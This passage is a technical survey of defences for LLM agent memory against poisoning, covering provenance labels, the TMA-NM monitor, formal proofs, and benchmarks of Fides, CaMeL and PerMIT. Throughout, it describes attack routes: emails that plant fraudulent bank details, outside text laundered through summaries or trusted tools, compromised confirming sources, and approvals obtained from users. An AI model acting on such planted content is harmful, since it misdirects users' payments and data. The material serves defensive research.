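The check uses only labels, so better wording doesn't help an attacker. But the labels have to survive when the agent rewrites its notes. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had small open models condense outside text into memories without asking them to track sources. On one set of attacks, 96–100% of the resulting memories presented outside content as the user's own history, an established workflow or something the user had confirmed. Xu and colleagues therefore keep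 the label in a separate field that the model cannot edit.

### One payment through the check

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) applies information-flow control to memories that persist across sessions. Its design, TMA-NM, places a monitor between the agent and its memory. When the agent writes a note, the monitor labels it based on the channel the content came through, not the content itself. Notes from the user or a trusted tool may support an action. The agent's own notes may inform answers. Notes from outside have no authority, but the agent can still quote them with their source.

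A note derived from outside text stays untrusted no matter how many times the agent rewrites it. The monitor can't observe what happens inside a tool, so it gives the tool's output the least trusted label among its inputs, including any memories the agent passed in. It labels the output trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and all the inputs are trusted.

Suppose an email says that a supplier has moved from bank account A to account B, and the agent summarises this in a note. Three weeks later, the user asks the agent to pay the supplier's $4,000 invoice, and the agent proposes a payment to B. The monitor then works through these steps:

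1. It picks out the value that matters for security, here account B.
2. It looks for untrusted notes among the retrieved ones that point to B. If there were none, it would allow the payment, but it finds the summary of the email.
3. It counts the independent trusted sources that confirm B, such as the company's supplier register and the bank's confirmation service. With two or more, it allows the payment and gives the note authority for later ones.
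4. With fewer than two, it looks for a fresh authorisation from the user for this payment.
5. Without one, it refuses.

If the email is a fraud, the register still lists A and the bank doesn't confirm B, so the agent has to ask the user. A hundred more emails that name B would make no difference, because only trusted sources count. The operator chooses those sources, so creating Sybil identities doesn't help the attacker either.

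The user's authorisation specifies the tool, the account and the amount. It also includes a timestamp and a one-time number, and can be used only once. If something changes the account after the user has approved the payment, the authorisation no longer matches and the monitor blocks the payment.

### Three theorems and 3,270 states

Louck described this cycle in TLA+, a language for modelling systems as states and steps, and used a model checker, a program that examines every state the model can reach. In plain words, the three theorems about this model are:

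- If the check relies on a note's text, or on a record of its history that rewriting can erase, an untrusted note can end up authorising an action. The checker found an example in three steps, in which the agent stores outside text, rewrites it and acts on it.
- The same can happen if the monitor does not fix a note's origin when the agent writes it.
- If the monitor fixes the origin at writing, and requires two independent confirmations or a fresh user authorisation, no untrusted note authorises an action without them in any of the 3,270 states the model can reach.

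The model has only three places for notes and at most two sessions. To extend the third theorem, Louck used an inductive invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that no single step can break, so it holds after any number of steps. The checker started from every state that satisfies the condition, including states the system could never reach, and confirmed that each possible step preserves it.

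It did this only for the small model. The argument that the number of notes and sessions makes no difference is by hand, and covers the four kinds of step in turn:

- Writing only fills an empty place, so it can't alter a note that has already led to an action.
- Rewriting changes a note's text and its links to other notes, but the check doesn't use either.
- Giving a note more authority requires two independent trusted sources.
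- Acting requires exactly the condition that the proof has to preserve.

Because of the last point, the proof mainly shows that no other step offers a way around the check. It assumes that the labels are correct. Louck leaves a computer-checked proof for memories of any size to future work. Jiang and colleagues have a computer-checked proof that covers runs of any length for the single-user core of PerMIT, which trusts only what the user has typed or confirmed. Neither proof guarantees that the software a company runs matches the model, though Louck also tested the monitor's code on 120 configurations and 64 sets of confirming sources.

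### The benchmark

Louck's benchmark covers 12 domains, including payroll and healthcare, and five kinds of consequential action, such as payments and data transfers. It was run on eight models from six companies, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which newer models have since replaced. Some attacks made the origin of the planted text obvious, while others obscured it by using the agent's own summaries, a trusted tool that passed along outside content, or several untrusted notes that seemed to confirm one another.

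| Defence | Attacks with a plain origin that succeeded | Attacks with an obscured origin that succeeded | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed legitimate actions allowed without asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust score based on content | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Record of how notes derive from one another | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Information-flow control that assumes a clean memory | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
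| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Once the attacker obscured the origin, a trust score based on content gave no protection. With TMA-NM, no attack succeeded in 192 trials of each route. Those trials alone can't rule out a true success rate of up to 2%, but the zero follows from a fixed rule and doesn't depend on how the models behave. Attacks also failed when the attackers knew the design and added false statements of approval to their text. Louck also reproduced four published memory attacks, which succeeded 38% of the time without a defence and in none of 1,152 trials with TMA-NM.

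The 100% for legitimate actions covers only actions that two trusted sources had confirmed. When a genuine detail came from outside and lacked that confirmation, TMA-NM never acted on it without asking the user. In a separate test, removing the confirmation route kept attacks at zero but reduced the share of completed tasks from 96% to 77%. Louck implemented the competing defences as simplified rules, so the table compares kinds of check and doesn't rank real products.

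### A limit on actions but not on beliefs

An attacker can fill a TMA-NM memory with false notes and displace it without limit. But if the origin labels are correct and the confirming sources are independent, the agent takes no unauthorised actions, even after ten million notes. This result does not require a limit on the attacker's share.

The agent's answers have no such protection. If the user asks for the supplier's account number, the agent may reply with B and say it came from an email. The user could then make the payment on the bank's own website, which the monitor doesn't control, or type B into the next request, which makes it the user's own statement. Louck reports that planted notes still strongly biased answers under every defence tested, including TMA-NM.

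Biased beliefs can also affect actions that pass the check. For example, the trust score of the vendor that writes its own reviews is untrusted because it comes from public reviews. But if the register and the bank both confirm the vendor's account, Louck's rule allows an order, even though the agent chose this vendor only because of the fake reviews. A planted note could also lead the agent not to pay a genuine invoice, which leaves no action to check.

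PerMIT limits beliefs more tightly by showing the agent only a reference in place of an unconfirmed note. Jiang and colleagues compare two runs with the same typed input and the same random choices but different untrusted memories. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be everything PerMIT displays for confirmation in the two runs, together with the decisions, and let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the agent's behaviour. Then

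$$D_1 = D_2 \implies B_1 = B_2$$

so a planted note can change what the agent does only by changing something on display. The reviewer may still approve a false claim, and once that happens the agent can read it and reason from it.

Hiding notes also solves a problem that TMA-NM does not. The monitor must trace a proposed value to the note it came from, but an agent that has read several untrusted notes might piece a value together in its own reasoning. Louck lists this as a limitation and suggests labelling individual values as they move through the system.

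### A compromised trusted tool

An attacker might take over one of the sources that confirm account details. In Louck's tests on three models, no attack succeeded when one compromised source confirmed a planted value, because the monitor requires two confirmations. When two independent sources were compromised, 67% of attacks succeeded, and requiring three confirmations reduced this to zero. When the two sources depended on the same provider, 67% of attacks succeeded against a monitor that simply counted confirmations, but none succeeded against one that counted only one confirmation per provider.

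In these tests, the compromised source confirmed a value from an untrusted note. A compromised tool is more dangerous when it supplies the account number itself. The monitor labels the tool's output as trusted, finds no untrusted note behind the payment and allows the payment at step 2 without counting confirmations. Louck calls a fully compromised trusted tool the main remaining risk. A company could require two confirmations for every large payment, whatever the label, but users would have to approve more payments.

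An operator can cause the same failure by mistake, for example by adding an email reader to the list of trusted tools. The reader may be genuine software on a secure connection, but it still returns text from strangers. Once it is on the list, any email it fetches in response to a trusted request can authorise a payment.

### When too much becomes untrusted

If everything derived from an untrusted input is untrusted, an agent that reads one web page may be unable to act for the rest of its task. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) describes this approach as safer but notes that it could prevent much of an agent's useful work. Costa and colleagues measured this loss of useful work on AgentDojo, a set of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with GPT-4o and no attacker present. Their design, Fides, keeps untrusted text out of the main model's context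 by storing it in a variable, which the model can pass to a tool without reading the text.

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | Fides with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messages | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Fides recovered part of the loss except on travel tasks, where the checks rarely blocked an ordinary agent and GPT-4o struggled to use the variables. With o1, a stronger model, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks.

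Sometimes an agent has to know what a text contains before it can decide what to do. Fides can then have a second model, which has no tools, read the text and return only "yes" or "no". A policy may let the agent act on this answer, because an attacker can influence only one bit. This bound applies to each step separately, and over twenty such answers an attacker could choose among about a million combinations, so a system that uses many answers would also need a limit on the total number of bits.

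Merging notes in long-term memory can make even the user's own statements untrusted. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested a system that combined notes on the same topic every five sessions and gave each merged note the least trusted label among its sources. The user's answer about a supplier's account could then be merged with a stranger's note, become untrusted and later expire, so the agent asked again. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, 80 of 155 exchanges with the user were about something the user had already supplied. Merging trusted and untrusted notes separately removed the repeated questions.

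### How often the user has to confirm

Motwani ran six current models through 60 simulated sessions of office work, with 150 planted items for each model. In one condition, the model could see the labels but nothing enforced them. In another, the system also blocked actions based on untrusted notes unless a simulated user approved them. This user wrongly approved one planted value in ten.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Labels visible only | Labels enforced |
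|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Visible labels were nearly enough for four of the models, but an operator can't be sure that they will work on the next version of a model. The planted texts were simple and were not adapted to the defence. Enforcement doesn't depend on how the text is worded, so cleverer text would mainly matter if it persuaded the user to approve the action.

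With enforcement on and no attacker present, every model completed 86% of requests without involving the user, down from 89–100%. The other 14% were 15 of the 105 requests, one for each genuine detail that came from outside. The agent asked the user about each detail the first time a request to act depended on it, so the number of questions grows with the number of outside facts the agent relies on, not with the number of requests. This is less of a burden than a source filter that discards outside claims, including genuine changes, because the agent keeps each claim and asks only when it needs to act.

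Louck reported no loss on legitimate actions, because two trusted sources had already confirmed them. Motwani's system had no such sources, so it sent every outside detail to the user. It is unknown how often a real company would have two independent sources for a routine payment.

Approvals are also the only point where an attacker can keep trying. When Motwani's simulated user approved half of the planted values, attacks on Llama 4 Maverick succeeded 15% of the time. A user who mistakenly approves one planted value in ten has an 88% chance of approving at least one out of twenty, if the mistakes are independent. The attacker can't trigger approval prompts at will, because one appears only when a request would use the planted value. But Microsoft warns that frequent approvals make people less vigilant.

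The designs differ in how long a mistake lasts. In Motwani's system, an approved value becomes the user's own statement, so the user answers only once, but a wrong answer stays in memory. PerMIT lets the agent reuse an approved value with the same tool, for any amount or purpose. Louck's authorisation covers a single payment, which limits the damage to that payment. The system must then ask the user again for the next one, unless trusted sources have confirmed the account.

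### What CaMeL and Fides assume about memory

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates planning from reading untrusted text. One model turns the user's request into a short program, and a second model without tools extracts information from the text. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), CaMeL records where every value came from and who may read it, and a policy checks these records before each tool call. Planning in advance works poorly when the next step depends on what the agent finds. Jiang and colleagues cite results from AgentDyn, a benchmark of such tasks, where none of the tested CaMeL configurations completed any task.

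CaMeL remains a research design. *CaMeLoT* adds formal checks of CaMeL's plans, and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) adapts the design to groups of agents. Fides has come closer to everyday use. Microsoft released it in May 2026 as an experimental part of its Agent Framework (Microsoft, *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent*, 2026), and an experimental version also exists for GitHub's command-line coding assistant.

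According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), CaMeL and Fides both trust the user, the planning model and the tools' software. Whether they also trust stored memory depends on how a developer connects it. The configuration meant to represent them in the fourth row of Louck's benchmark table treats every retrieved note as clean, so even attacks with an obvious origin succeeded 84% of the time. Jiang and colleagues object that this result applies only to that configuration and doesn't show that real deployments would fail.

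The formal model behind Fides supports the objection. It labels every item in the data store that tools read and write, and a tool's result inherits the labels of the items the tool has read. If an agent's memory were part of this store and kept its labels between sessions, a planted note would still be labelled untrusted when the agent retrieved it. Costa and colleagues didn't test this, since each AgentDojo task is independent of the others. Xu and colleagues add that neither CaMeL nor Fides was designed to preserve a source's authority when a model condenses its memories.

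Defaults matter if labels get lost. According to Microsoft's documentation, Fides treats unlabelled tool output as untrusted but other unlabelled content as trusted. A planted note that lost its label would therefore stay untrusted if the agent fetched it with a memory tool. If a developer instead loaded the unlabelled note straight into the model's context, it could authorise a payment.
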